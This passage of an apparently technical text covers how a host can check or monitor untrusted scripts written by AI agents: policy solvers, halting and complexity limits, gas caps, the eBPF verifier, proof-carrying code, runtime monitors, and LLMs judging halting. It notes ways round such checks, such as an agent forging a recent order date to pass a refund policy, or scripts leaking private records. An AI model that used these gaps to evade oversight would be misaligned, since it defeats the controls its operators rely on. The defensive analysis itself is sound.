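A solver can determine whether a script or policy obeys the written rule, but the rule may not match what the shop intended. A refund of −5,000 satisfies the rule "Every refund is at most 100". If the payment tool treats a negative refund as a charge, a script can obey the rule and still take 5,000 from the customer. The rule also allows refunds for parcels that arrived safely.

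A rule may also depend on information that the agent controls. An example policy from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The policy takes this date from the tool call's inputs, which the language model writes. A solver can prove that the policy blocks every request with an old date, but a request with a false recent date will pass unless the tool checks the date against the shop's records. By contrast, the customer's tier in the AWS examples comes from a login token that the model cannot change.

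Translating rules from English adds another source of mistakes. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that drafts Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and company documents, with a step intended to ensure that the policies reflect the spirit of the originals. No solver can prove that they do, because the originals are not formulas. But tools can make the consequences of a rule easier to see. Cedar's analysis can show when a policy change allows requests that the old version blocked. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that AWS's Greenlight service shows staff which recorded tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Staff still have to decide whether those calls should have gone through.

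## Halting, running time and step limits

A solver can show that a script obeys the refund cap, but the shop's server also has to finish running it. A halting language guarantees only that every script finishes eventually. This LOOP program puts 1 in X and then doubles it N times:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
    LOOP X
        X = X + 1
    END
END
```

If N holds 64, the first round of the outer loop adds 1 to X, the second adds 2, the third adds 4, and the last adds 2⁶³. With the increment before the loop, that makes 2⁶⁴ increments, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which take about 585 years at a billion per second. If a script set N to the length of a customer's complaint, a 64-character complaint could block the server for centuries.

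### Nested loops and growth

Meyer and Ritchie showed that the depth of nesting limits how long a LOOP program can run. They defined a series of functions in which fₙ₊₁(x) is the result of starting with 1 and applying fₙ x times. If a program has k instructions and its loops are nested n deep, its running time is at most the result of applying fₙ k times to the largest starting number.

In the 1950s the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk had already sorted the primitive recursive functions by how fast they grow. Each level of the *Grzegorczyk hierarchy* starts from a faster-growing function than the last, roughly addition, multiplication, exponentiation and so on. The level also includes every function that can be built by combining functions in it, or by applying primitive recursion to them if the result never exceeds some function already in the level. Meyer and Ritchie's classes match his levels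 exactly from two nested loops upwards.

| Depth of nesting | Bounding function | Its value at x = 4 | Grzegorczyk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 8 | No exact match |
| 2 | 2ˣ | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | A tower of x twos, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 … | 65,536 | 4 |
| 4 | The tower function, repeated x times | A tower of 65,536 twos | 5 |

Meyer and Ritchie conceded that such bounds have little practical value. They wrote that a program whose running time has no bound smaller than f₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because on any input above 2 it would run for longer than the galaxy will exist.

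The bounds can also be far higher than the actual running time. A program that clears T and then runs `LOOP T` never executes the loop body, however many loops are nested inside it. A checker can recognise this case, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that, for programs with three or more levels of nesting, no algorithm can always decide whether the running time stays within the bounds for one level fewer.

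The shop's second question is whether a script finishes within a stated polynomial number of steps. For LOOP, no algorithm can decide even whether *some* polynomial is enough. To see why, we can replace the e-mail in `slow_leak` with the doubling program and set N to the length of the complaint. The script still takes polynomial time if M never halts, but if M halts, every sufficiently long complaint triggers the doubling and the running time is exponential.

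### Languages that allow only polynomial time

The doubling program is slow because the inner loop runs X times and the outer loop keeps increasing X. In the refund script, the number of rounds comes from the customer's record, and nothing in the loop changes it. In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook turned this difference into a rule that a compiler can check.

An earlier definition by Alan Cobham had allowed a function to call itself only if its results never grew longer than those of a function already admitted. Heraud and Nowak (2011), in *A Formalization of Polytime Functions*, point out that somebody has to prove this for each function, so a host cannot check it automatically. Bellantoni and Cook instead divide the inputs of every function into two kinds, separated by a semicolon. *Normal* inputs, on the left, can control how often a function repeats its work. *Safe* inputs,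 on the right, cannot. In Heraud and Nowak's version all values are texts of 0s and 1s, and there are three main rules:

1. The basic operations act on safe inputs. They add a bit to the end of a text, remove the last bit, or choose between texts by looking at the last bit of another.
2. A recursive function works through a normal input one bit at a time. In each round it receives its result so far as a safe input.
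3. When one function's result becomes another's normal input, it must have been computed from normal inputs alone.

As *Cyclic Implicit Complexity* (2021) explains, a normal value can therefore move to a safe position, but a safe value can never move to a normal one. Here are addition and multiplication, with the length of a text standing for a number:

```
plus(empty; y)      = y
plus(x + a bit; y)  = plus(x; y) followed by 1

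mult(empty, y;)     = empty
mult(x + a bit, y;) = plus(y; mult(x, y;))
```

In each round, `mult` uses `plus` to add the length of y to its result so far. The repetition inside `plus` is controlled by y, which is normal, and the result so far goes into the safe position. Both definitions obey the rules. Repeated doubling does not:

```
power(empty;)       = 1
power(x + a bit;)   = plus(power(x;); power(x;))
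```

The first input of `plus` must be normal, but `power(x;)` is safe because it is an intermediate result of a recursion. The compiler rejects the definition for the same reason that the LOOP program is slow. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) states the principle as a rule that recursively computed values may serve as data "but not as fresh control for further recursion".

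Every program that obeys the rules runs in polynomial time. The main step in the proof is that a function's result can be longer than its longest safe input by at most a polynomial in the lengths of its normal inputs. Each round of a recursion therefore adds at most a polynomial amount to the result's length, whereas each round of the doubling program multiplies that length. The number of rounds is the length of a normal input, so the final length is polynomial too.

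The language can also compute every function computable in polynomial time. Suppose a Turing machine takes at most n³ steps on inputs of length n. A program in the restricted language can use `mult` twice to build a text of length n³. This text can control a new recursion because it depends only on normal inputs. The program then recurses on the text, simulating one step of the machine for each bit.

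However, the language excludes many *programs* that run in polynomial time. Insertion sort, for example, sorts all but one item of a list and then goes through the sorted part to find the place for the last item. It takes about n² steps, but it breaks the rules because it loops over its own partial result, so a programmer has to sort the list another way. Some exclusions are unavoidable, because no compiler can accept exactly the LOOP programs that run in polynomial time. That property is undecidable.

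Heraud and Nowak implemented the rules in the proof assistant Coq, mainly for proofs in cryptography, which often assume that an attacker has only polynomial time. They also show how to compute an explicit polynomial that bounds a program's running time. If this polynomial is below n², the answer to the shop's second question is yes. If it is higher, the script may still be fast enough, because the bound can overestimate the running time. A polynomial-time script can also be very slow. One that takes n⁷ steps needs 10²¹ steps for an input of length 1,000, or about 32,000 years at a billion steps a second.

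### Deciding how fast values grow

In *On Decidable Growth-Rate Properties of Imperative Programs*, Ben-Amram (2010) argues that languages designed for one complexity class tend to be too cumbersome for practical programming. He proposes letting programmers write normally and having a tool warn them about slow programs. The tool would first translate each program into a simpler language for which an algorithm can decide growth rates.

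In 2008, Ben-Amram, Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen found such a language. Its programs can copy, add and multiply whole numbers. The command `loop X` repeats a block at most X times, and the block may not change X. The language has no conditions, so an `if` in the original program becomes `choose`, which may take either branch. It also has no subtraction or constants, so a program cannot maintain the flags and counters needed to simulate M.

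For this language, an algorithm decides in polynomial time which variables are bounded by a polynomial in the inputs. It can also decide whether the running time is linear, polynomial or neither. The algorithm records how each variable depends on the others. A variable grows in proportion to the number of rounds if a loop adds something to it in every round, but exponentially if the loop multiplies it in every round.

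Ben-Amram's 2010 paper adds a command that resets a variable to zero. The problem remains decidable but becomes PSPACE-complete, because the effect of a command can now depend on which variables are zero. He gives two programs that differ only in their last assignment:

```
loop X4 { X3 := X1 + X2;  choose { X1 := X3 } or { X2 := X3 } }

loop X4 { X3 := X1 + X2;  choose { X1 := X3 } or { X2 := 0 } }
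```

If X1 and X2 both start at 1 in the first program and the choices alternate, the sums are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, which grow exponentially. In the second program, X2 never increases, so each round adds at most the original value of X2 to X1, and growth stays polynomial.

The algorithm is exact for the simplified language and sound for the original one. A verdict of "polynomial" also holds for the original program, because the simplified version allows everything the original can do and possibly more. A verdict of "not polynomial" may be a false alarm. For example, the Fibonacci growth cannot happen if the conditions in the original never let the choices alternate. *Flowchart Programs, Regular Expressions, and Decidability of Polynomial Growth-Rate* (Ben-Amram and Pineles, 2014) extends the approach to flowchart programs.

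A host that wants a number of steps needs a different tool, such as automatic amortized resource analysis, which assigns credits to each item of data and checks that they cover every operation. In the refund script, each order needs three credits, for the loop, the `if` and a possible refund. Sending the e-mail, reading the record and ending the loop need three more, so a record with k orders takes at most 3k + 3 steps if each operation counts as one. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* describes which programs the method can handle, partly so that programmers can understand why an analysis has failed. Infer's *Cost* documents a similar analysis for everyday code, which estimates that a simple loop over a list of length n takes 8n + 16 steps. A host can rely on such an estimate for untrusted code only if it is never too low.

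### A step limit on any language

A much simpler way to make every program halt is to add a counter to Python that stops each program after 2⁶⁴ steps. The resulting language is no longer Turing-complete, but no programmer would notice the difference, since the counter would take centuries to run out.

In practice, a Python script is exactly as hard to check with the step cap as without it. Capped Python looks easier to check than LOOP only in principle, where the host could try every input that matters because a run of at most 2⁶⁴ steps can read at most 2⁶⁴ symbols. Knowing only that a language is not Turing-complete therefore barely helps a host check its scripts. The finite-state scripts and the Cedar policies were easy to check because of particular restrictions that capped Python lacks.

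A host can also choose a much smaller limit, such as 10,000 steps, and apply it to scripts in any language. A host that accepts LOOP scripts needs a step limit too, because programs like the one that doubles X can run for too long.

The main argument for a bound known in advance is that a step limit can interrupt a script between two actions. Suppose a script must send a customer an acknowledgement and refund five lost orders, but it reaches its limit after the second refund. If the shop runs the script again from the beginning, it sends a second acknowledgement and, unless the refund tool rejects duplicates, refunds the first two orders again.

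The shop can avoid this by using the bound of 3k + 3 steps. A limit of 10,000 steps is enough for any record with up to 3,332 orders. The shop keeps the records, so it can count a customer's orders before starting the script and pass larger records to staff. The step limit then stays in place without interrupting any run.

The shop could also keep the step limit but queue the script's e-mails and refunds, carrying them out only after the script has finished. The script could still read the record immediately. If the script reaches the limit, the shop discards the queue. This works for the refund script because it never uses the result of an e-mail or a refund. It would not work for a script that issues a refund, checks whether the payment succeeded, and then tells the customer.

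A script with a static bound can still stop partway for other reasons. The server may lose power after the second refund, or the payment system may stop responding. A careful shop therefore needs a way to resume or undo interrupted scripts anyway, which reduces the advantage of knowing the bound.

The argument from capacity planning seems weaker, because a static bound saves the shop money but does not make the server any safer. If the shop expects 10,000 complaints in an hour and allows each script 10,000 steps, it needs at most 100 million steps, whatever the scripts do. A static bound gives a tighter figure. If no customer has more than 100 orders, the refund script takes at most 303 steps, and the shop needs about 3 million.

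### Bitcoin Script and Ethereum's gas

Bitcoin and Ethereum take opposite approaches to programs that might never halt. In both networks, many computers run the same untrusted programs, so one that never halts could block all of them.

Bitcoin Script is a small language for stating who may spend an amount of bitcoin. A script can require, for example, signatures from any two of three people. The language has no loops, so each instruction runs at most once, and a script can't execute more instructions than it contains. To repeat an operation, an author has to copy the code.

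Ethereum's designers considered leaving loops out as well, but Ethereum programs, called contracts, can still run for a very long time without loops by calling one another. In a chain of 51 loop-free contracts, where each of the first 50 calls the next one twice and the last performs a single step, the last one runs 2⁵⁰ times, which takes 13 days at a billion runs a second. Even if the network recorded each contract's maximum running time, it might be unable to add these up beforehand, because a running contract can compute the address of the contract it calls next.

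Ethereum allows loops and charges for computation in units called *gas*. According to an early Ethereum Foundation announcement (2014), each transaction must state a maximum number of steps, and the system deducts the fee for all of them at the start. If a transaction runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee.

Undoing the changes matters for security as well as convenience. A contract might pay out a customer's balance and then set the balance to zero. If the payment stood after the gas ran out, an attacker could supply enough gas for only the first step and then withdraw the same money again. Ethereum prevents this by reversing the payment, which it can do because the payment is only an entry in its own ledger. The shop could also reverse a refund in its own accounts, but it could not recall an e-mail that had already been sent.

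For years, a single transaction could use all the gas available in a *block*, the batch of transactions the network processes together. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed a cap of 2²⁴ gas, about 16.8 million, to make costs more predictable and attacks harder. *Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions over six months and found that the cap would mostly affect a small number of sophisticated users. The cap took effect on 3 December 2025, according to the blockchain company Tatum. The developers also want to test blocks of 200 million gas, about twelve times the cap, but they have postponed the test, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*.

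Every Ethereum transaction halts under the cap of 2²⁴ gas, as does every program in Python with a step limit, but Ethereum's cap is small enough to protect the network.

The opinion piece *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* argues that gas addresses the wrong problem, because a new contract's effect on the rest of the system matters more than whether the contract stops. It claims that with a Turing-complete language, the only way to learn that effect is to run everything. This claim is too strong, since people can prove facts about particular contracts. A language whose programs always halt, such as LOOP, would not be enough either, because its scripts' effects are also undecidable. But the piece is right that a step limit doesn't show what a program will do before it stops.

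The table compares the three ways to make sure that a script ends, assuming that every tool call returns.

| | Halting by construction | Static time bound | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LOOP | Bellantoni and Cook's language, Bitcoin Script | Ethereum's gas |
| What the host knows before the run | The script will finish | The script will finish within a computed number of steps | The script will finish or be cut off within a chosen number of steps |
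| Longest possible run | Can be centuries, even on small inputs | Depends on the bound, which may be too high to be useful | Whatever the host allows |
| Half-finished actions | None caused by the language, but the host will need a step limit too | None caused by time, if the host refuses inputs with too high a bound | Possible, unless the host can undo or delay actions |
| Cost to programmers | No open-ended loops | Some fast programs also fail the check | Any language, but long runs fail partway |

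## Conservative checks, attached proofs and runtime monitors

A step limit makes every script stop, but a script can mail out a customer's notes in its first ten steps. If the shop needs a language so expressive that no checker can decide exactly which scripts break its mail and refund rules, it can use a sound checker, which will reject some scripts that obey them. It can also require authors to prove that their scripts obey the rules, or monitor each script as it runs and stop it just before a violation.

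### The eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel contains a checker that is meant to be sound and runs on a great many servers. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a faulty program inside it can crash the machine or expose all its data. eBPF lets users add small programs to the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs consist of simple instructions that operate on eleven 64-bit registers. Before the kernel accepts a program, the checker, called the *verifier*, has to establish that the program accesses only permitted memory and halts on every input. Unlike LOOP programs, eBPF programs can jump back to earlier instructions, so the verifier has to guarantee halting because the grammar does not.

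The verifier follows the program's paths one at a time and records a range of possible values for each register. Suppose register r1 holds a number from 5 to 15:

```
if r1 > 10 goto big      (r1 is from 5 to 15)
...
big:                     (r1 is from 11 to 15)
r1 = r1 + 10             (r1 is from 21 to 25)
```

If the program then reads entry r1 of a table, the verifier allows it when the table has entries 0 to 25 but rejects it when the table ends at entry 20. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the verifier keeps four ranges per register, because a program can treat the same bits as signed or unsigned and as a 32-bit or 64-bit number. It also keeps a pattern of known and unknown bits, such as 01x0, which stands for 4 or 6. The ranges and the pattern should include every value that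 can occur, so that no dangerous program passes. They may also include values that never occur, which can cause the verifier to reject a harmless program.

The verifier must also finish in a reasonable time. Before 2019, an eBPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. Linux 5.2 raised the maximum to a million for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 began to accept loops that the verifier can follow to their end, one iteration at a time. The verifier also stops after examining a million instructions across all paths, and a 50-instruction loop that runs 1,000 times uses 50,000 of these. Twenty `if` statements in a row can create 2²⁰ paths, which is over a million, so the verifier skips a path when it has already checked an equivalent state. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the trade-off: an overly conservative verifier rejects many valid programs, but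 a more precise one may not finish within its limit.

Loops remain a problem for the BPF verifier. According to the LWN article *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, checking a loop one iteration at a time can make the verifier hit its instruction limit when a better method would not. The developer Eduard Zingerman presented unfinished work on such a method in 2026.

### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

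Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. It stores two lists of function calls, one after the other, in a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```
used = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if used < 0: return
get_stack(buffer + used, 800 - used)
```

The function `get_stack` writes at most as many bytes as its last argument allows. It returns the number written, or a negative number if there was an error. The second call starts after the bytes already used and may fill only the remaining space, so it can never write past byte 800. The verifier, however, calculates as follows:

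| Quantity | Range in the verifier | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second write | 0 to 800 | `used` |
| Maximum length of the second write | 0 to 800 | 800 − `used` |
| Furthest possible end | 0 to 1,600 | 800 |

Each range is correct by itself, but the verifier doesn't track that a later start means a shorter write. It can't rule out a write that ends at byte 1,600, so it rejects the program. The shop would have the same problem if it used ranges to check the script that limits each customer's total refunds to 100. The variables `paid` and `left` each range from 0 to 100, and a check that doesn't track that they add up to 100 would have to allow for a refund that brings the total to 200.

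The verifier can also reject a program because of code that never runs. Suppose its range for r1 is 0 to 15, its bit pattern shows that r1 is exactly 15, and the program branches on r1 ≤ 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10, which contradicted the bit pattern. It then reset r1 to "any value" and continued, so it could reject the program for something that would happen only on this impossible path. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that contradictions of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one case, the networking system Cilium could not load valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

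The remedy is a fast test of whether any number fits all the ranges and the bit pattern. For example, if the range is 5 to 11, the pattern x100 allows only 4 and 12. The test finds that 5 does not fit the pattern and that the next number that does, 12, is outside the range. No value is possible, so the verifier can drop the branch. The test made verification 1.48% slower on average. Linux has adopted the operation that finds the next fitting number. An earlier project, Agni, had proved the verifier's range calculations sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1, but its proofs did not reveal this problem because they assumed that at least one value was possible.

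The verifier also sometimes accepts unsafe programs. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, Sun and Su attribute a continuing series of such bugs to the verifier's complexity and frequent updates.

False rejections create a lot of work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three popular eBPF projects had made to get programs past the verifier, and found that all 72 original programs were safe. In another project, BMC, developers had to split their code into seven programs to stay within the verifier's limits. Many programs pass only if the compiler optimises them in a particular way, because the verifier accepts only certain code patterns. The error message may not help developers find the problem. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points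 out that the message marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where it lost the information it needed to accept the program.

Developers could instead write kernel extensions in a safe general-purpose language such as Rust, but Cai and colleagues object that the kernel would then have to trust Rust's runtime system.

### Proof-carrying code

The verifier rejects the program with the 800-byte buffer because it cannot find a proof that the program is safe, although a short one exists. In 1997, George Necula proposed that the program's author should find the proof and send it with the program, so that the host only has to check it. He called this *proof-carrying code*.

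The invariant for the script with `paid` and `left` is a small example. If the author sends it along with the script, the shop only needs its solver to check it. The shop doesn't have to trust the author, because a false invariant fails the check.

The code's author therefore has to find the proof. The host has to state its rules precisely, maintain a proof checker, and spend some time on each check. In Necula's original version, people wrote the proofs by hand. Schneider notes that a compiler can produce the proofs automatically for certain rules if the programmer uses a type-safe language.

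Whichever sound proof checker the host uses, some safe programs have no proof that it would accept. If every script that obeys the mail rule had such a proof, the shop could confirm that any of them is safe by trying all possible texts as proofs until one passed. But no method can confirm every safe script in finite time, whether the scripts are written in LOOP or a Turing-complete language. For other safe scripts, a proof may exist that nobody has found. The script that sends mail only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture is probably safe, but its author would have to prove the conjecture to prove it safe.

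### Proofs for eBPF programs

Linux developers are now considering a limited form of proof-carrying code. Sun (2025), in the patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, presents the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which asks for a proof only when the verifier's own analysis fails. The verifier then writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails there. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, the formula is roughly:

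```
0 ≤ used ≤ 800  and  used + (800 − used) > 800
```

An SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula has no solution, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof essentially cancels `used` against −`used`, which leaves 800 > 800, which is false. The full proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, mostly because 20 steps handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, is closer to Necula's idea because its compiler produces the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file.

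BCF made the kernel accept 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, according to a passage of Sun's proposal that the kernel developer Starovoitov (2025) quotes in his reply. Sun explained that he started with 1,588 program files, many of them compiled from the same source code with different settings, and kept only the 512 that led the verifier through different analyses. Because the verifier had rejected all of these programs, the result does not show how many safe eBPF programs the verifier rejects overall.

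With BCF, the kernel's safety also depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, about five thousand lines of C. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without checking them, and some of its algebraic rules were wrong. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof that made the kernel accept an unsafe program.

They then wrote a replacement called Keel and proved, in the proof language Lean, that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. They also proved that Keel makes no memory errors and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted every proof the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones it had rejected. Keel also rejected the forged proofs. Inside the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall. The guarantee still depends on the C compiler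 and on the verifier generating the right formula.

Restricting the proof language could make such a checker simpler. A project presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) uses a small language for facts about eBPF programs, with a fixed set of reasoning steps and limits on proof size. Its developers say their early prototype can handle a useful subset of programs.

Solvers find the proofs for BCF automatically, but they can't do this for every kind of rule. Proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel is correct took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes writing such large proofs as still highly manual, and presents a system in which language models help search for them. An AI model that writes scripts for the shop could also try to write the proofs. The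 shop would be safe even if the model were unreliable, because the checker would reject invalid proofs. But if the model often failed to find a proof, the shop would have to refuse many harmless scripts.

### Runtime monitors

A monitor follows a program as it runs and stops it before it breaks a rule. Schneider's monitors use the same automata that the shop used to check finite-state scripts in advance. The host keeps track of the automaton's current state and looks up the corresponding move whenever the script requests a tool call. It carries out the call if the automaton allows the move and ends the script otherwise.

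A runtime monitor can enforce the mail rule in any language. When `slow_leak` reads the customer's record, the rule automaton moves from `unread` to `seen`. If the script later requests an e-mail, the host ends the script instead of sending it. The host does not have to predict whether the simulated program M halts, because it acts only when the script requests an e-mail. The monitor also causes no false rejections for this rule, since it stops only runs that were about to break it.

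But monitoring, like a step limit, may stop a script halfway through its work. It also slows programs down, and the shop may use a faulty script for months before learning of the fault. The monitor must also observe every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the rule has to cover them all.

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every rule. Schneider shows that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which forbid some bad event that one can recognise after finitely many steps. His argument rests on what such a monitor can observe and do:

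- It observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run separately. This excludes exact rules about information flow, which depend on what would have happened in other runs.
- It cannot observe the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before taking them.
- It has to step in at some definite moment. Any run that it forbids must therefore already be unacceptable after finitely many steps.

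"Every customer with a lost parcel eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because however long a script has run without paying, it may still pay later. Halting it would prevent that payment. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, such as "the script never takes more than 1,000 steps without paying". A monitor can enforce this by halting the script after step 1,000, but the customer still has no refund. Halting can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after the script stops.

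### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with checking in advance and with *program rewriting*, in which the host changes an untrusted program before running it. The new program must always obey the rule, and it must behave equivalently to the original if the original already obeyed it.

A checker that accepts or rejects programs before they run can enforce exactly the decidable rules. One such rule is that a program halts within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the host can try all possibilities. For an undecidable rule, such as "the program eventually halts", the checker has to enforce a stricter, decidable rule instead.

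A monitor can run a checker as soon as a program starts, so it can enforce every rule that a checker can decide, except a rule that no program satisfies. It can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as the mail rule. A monitor can enforce a rule only if an algorithm can confirm in finite time that a program breaks it. Schneider's earlier work suggested that this condition was also roughly sufficient, but Hamlen and colleagues found exceptions.

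One of their exceptions applies to the shop. A script might announce that it has finished with an order, and the shop would then hand the order to another script. The rule is that a script may not change an order after announcing that it has finished with it. If the shop cannot withdraw the first script's access, a monitor that waits for a forbidden change will detect it too late, when both scripts are already working on the same order. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the script will ever change the order again, and no algorithm can do that for every script. Monitors can therefore enforce only rules whose violations they can detect in time to act.

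Rewriting can enforce rules that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence untrusted programs must not discover. In the shop, the secret might be a note in a customer's record saying that the staff suspect fraud. A script must behave as it would if the note did not exist. This rule depends on comparing two possible runs, so a monitor that observes only one of them cannot enforce it. But the host can replace every `read_record` in the script with a version that leaves out the note. Scripts that ignored the note behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The host does not need to determine which kind of script it has received. Here the shop could get the same result by changing the tool itself, which would be an ordinary access limit.

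Even rewriting cannot enforce some rules, such as the rule that a program must halt on at least one input. A rewriter would have to repair every program that breaks this rule without changing the behaviour of any that obeys it. Hamlen and colleagues show that one could use such a rewriter to solve an undecidable problem.

| | Checking in advance | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule it can enforce exactly | The program halts within 100 steps | No mail after a private read | The program acts as if a secret note did not exist |
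| What the host knows before the run | The original program obeys the rule | Any run that is about to break the rule will end early | The new program obeys the rule |
| Main disadvantage | False rejections when the exact rule is undecidable | Runs that stop halfway, and slower programs | Changed programs, and a rewriting tool that the host must trust |

A host can combine these methods. The eBPF Foundation describes ePass, a project that keeps the eBPF verifier but rewrites programs to add runtime checks. One check is a counter that ends a program if it executes too many instructions. According to a second eBPF Foundation post, the verifier then no longer has to assume the largest possible number of iterations for every loop. In tests, real programs that the verifier had rejected ran safely with very little slowdown. Sun and Su also use runtime enforcement, but to protect against mistakes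 in the verifier itself.

### Asking an AI model whether a program halts

A host could also ask an AI model whether an untrusted program halts. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. A model could classify each program as always halting, able to run forever, or unknown. If it classified a program as able to run forever, it also had to supply a *witness*, a graph describing an endless run, which a separate tool then checked.

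The competition's scoring rules punish wrong answers severely:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "always halts" | 2 |
| Correct "can run forever", with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "can run forever", with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "always halts" | −32 |

One wrong "always halts" therefore cancels out sixteen correct ones. To avoid such mistakes, the researchers collected twenty answers per program from each model, drew ten at random, and counted any disagreement among the ten as "unknown". With this voting, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. Voting makes a large difference for weaker models such as Qwen3-32B, which scored 225 with single answers and 2,895 with voting. The comparison with the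 competition's tools is approximate, because the models and the tools ran on different hardware with different limits.

The models were much worse at supplying evidence. When they correctly answered that a program could run forever, GPT-5 gave a valid witness in only 41.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40.7%. Most invalid witnesses had the right format but described a run that the checking tool did not accept. Scores also fell as programs became longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once.

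The witness format may be part of the problem. In another test, the researchers asked for a formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula in 87% of its attempts on 40 short programs, and in 76.7% on another 40 whose conditions involved products or squares. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and later models may well do better.

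However, even a much higher score would not give a host the kind of guarantee that a sound checker gives. The score is an average over a fixed set of programs from many contributors, who mostly did not write them to deceive a language model. Someone who writes an untrusted program may intend to deceive the model, and can try one version after another until it makes a mistake. A high average is weak evidence that the model is right about a program chosen this way.

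A host mostly needs to know that a program halts, but in this study a model could say so without giving any evidence. The proof about `contrary` also applies to language models, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed way of choosing its answer is a program. If somebody builds a version of `contrary` around the model, the model can avoid a wrong answer about that program only by answering "unknown" or never answering.

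A model is more useful to a host if it must supply evidence that its code halts along with the code itself. For a loop, this evidence could be a whole-number quantity that never becomes negative and gets smaller in every round, such as the number of orders still to process in the refund script. If the loop uses only operations that fit a decidable logic, a solver can check the quantity the model suggests. A wrong suggestion then leads at worst to the rejection of a program that does halt.

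## What restricted languages cannot express

Restricting a language creates three problems for programmers. Some functions become impossible to compute. Others remain computable, but may require an enormously longer program than they would in Python. Many ordinary programs can still be written at a reasonable length, but become awkward to write.

### The missing evaluator

An *evaluator* for a language takes the text of any program p and an input x, and returns p's output on x. Programmers have written evaluators for Python in Python. No LOOP program can be an evaluator for LOOP. Suppose there were one, called `run`. LOOP registers can hold texts coded as numbers, so this would be a LOOP program too:

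```
def diagonal(x):
    return run(x, x) + 1
```

Let d be the text of `diagonal`. `diagonal` returns `run(d, d) + 1` on input d. But `run` is an evaluator, so `run(d, d)` is the output of `diagonal` on d, and this output would have to equal itself plus one, which is impossible. The same definition causes no contradiction in Python, because `diagonal` calls itself forever on this input and never returns a number.

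Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, note that essentially the same proof works for any class of functions that return a result on every input, as long as the class allows steps such as adding one. A stronger language whose programs all halt can express an evaluator for LOOP, but not one for itself. The shop therefore has to write the software that runs its LOOP scripts in another language. It also can't use a LOOP script to run arbitrary LOOP scripts to completion, for example to test them.

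A script can still run another one for a limited number of steps, as `slow_leak` does. Greg Brown built such a program in System T (*A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, 2024). Every System T program halts, because each loop's number of rounds is set before it starts, but functions can take other functions as arguments. Given the text of a System T program and a large enough step limit, Brown's program computes that program's final form. No System T program can compute a large enough limit from the text of every program, because combining it with Brown's program would give one that needs no limit, which Andrej Bauer had proved impossible.

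### The Ackermann function

The usual example of a function beyond LOOP is the Ackermann function:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

Each call either lowers m, or keeps m and lowers n. Between two reductions of m, n can fall only finitely often, so the computation always halts. The values grow quickly with m:

| m | A(m, n) | A(m, 2) |
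|---|---|---|
| 0 | n + 1 | 3 |
| 1 | n + 2 | 4 |
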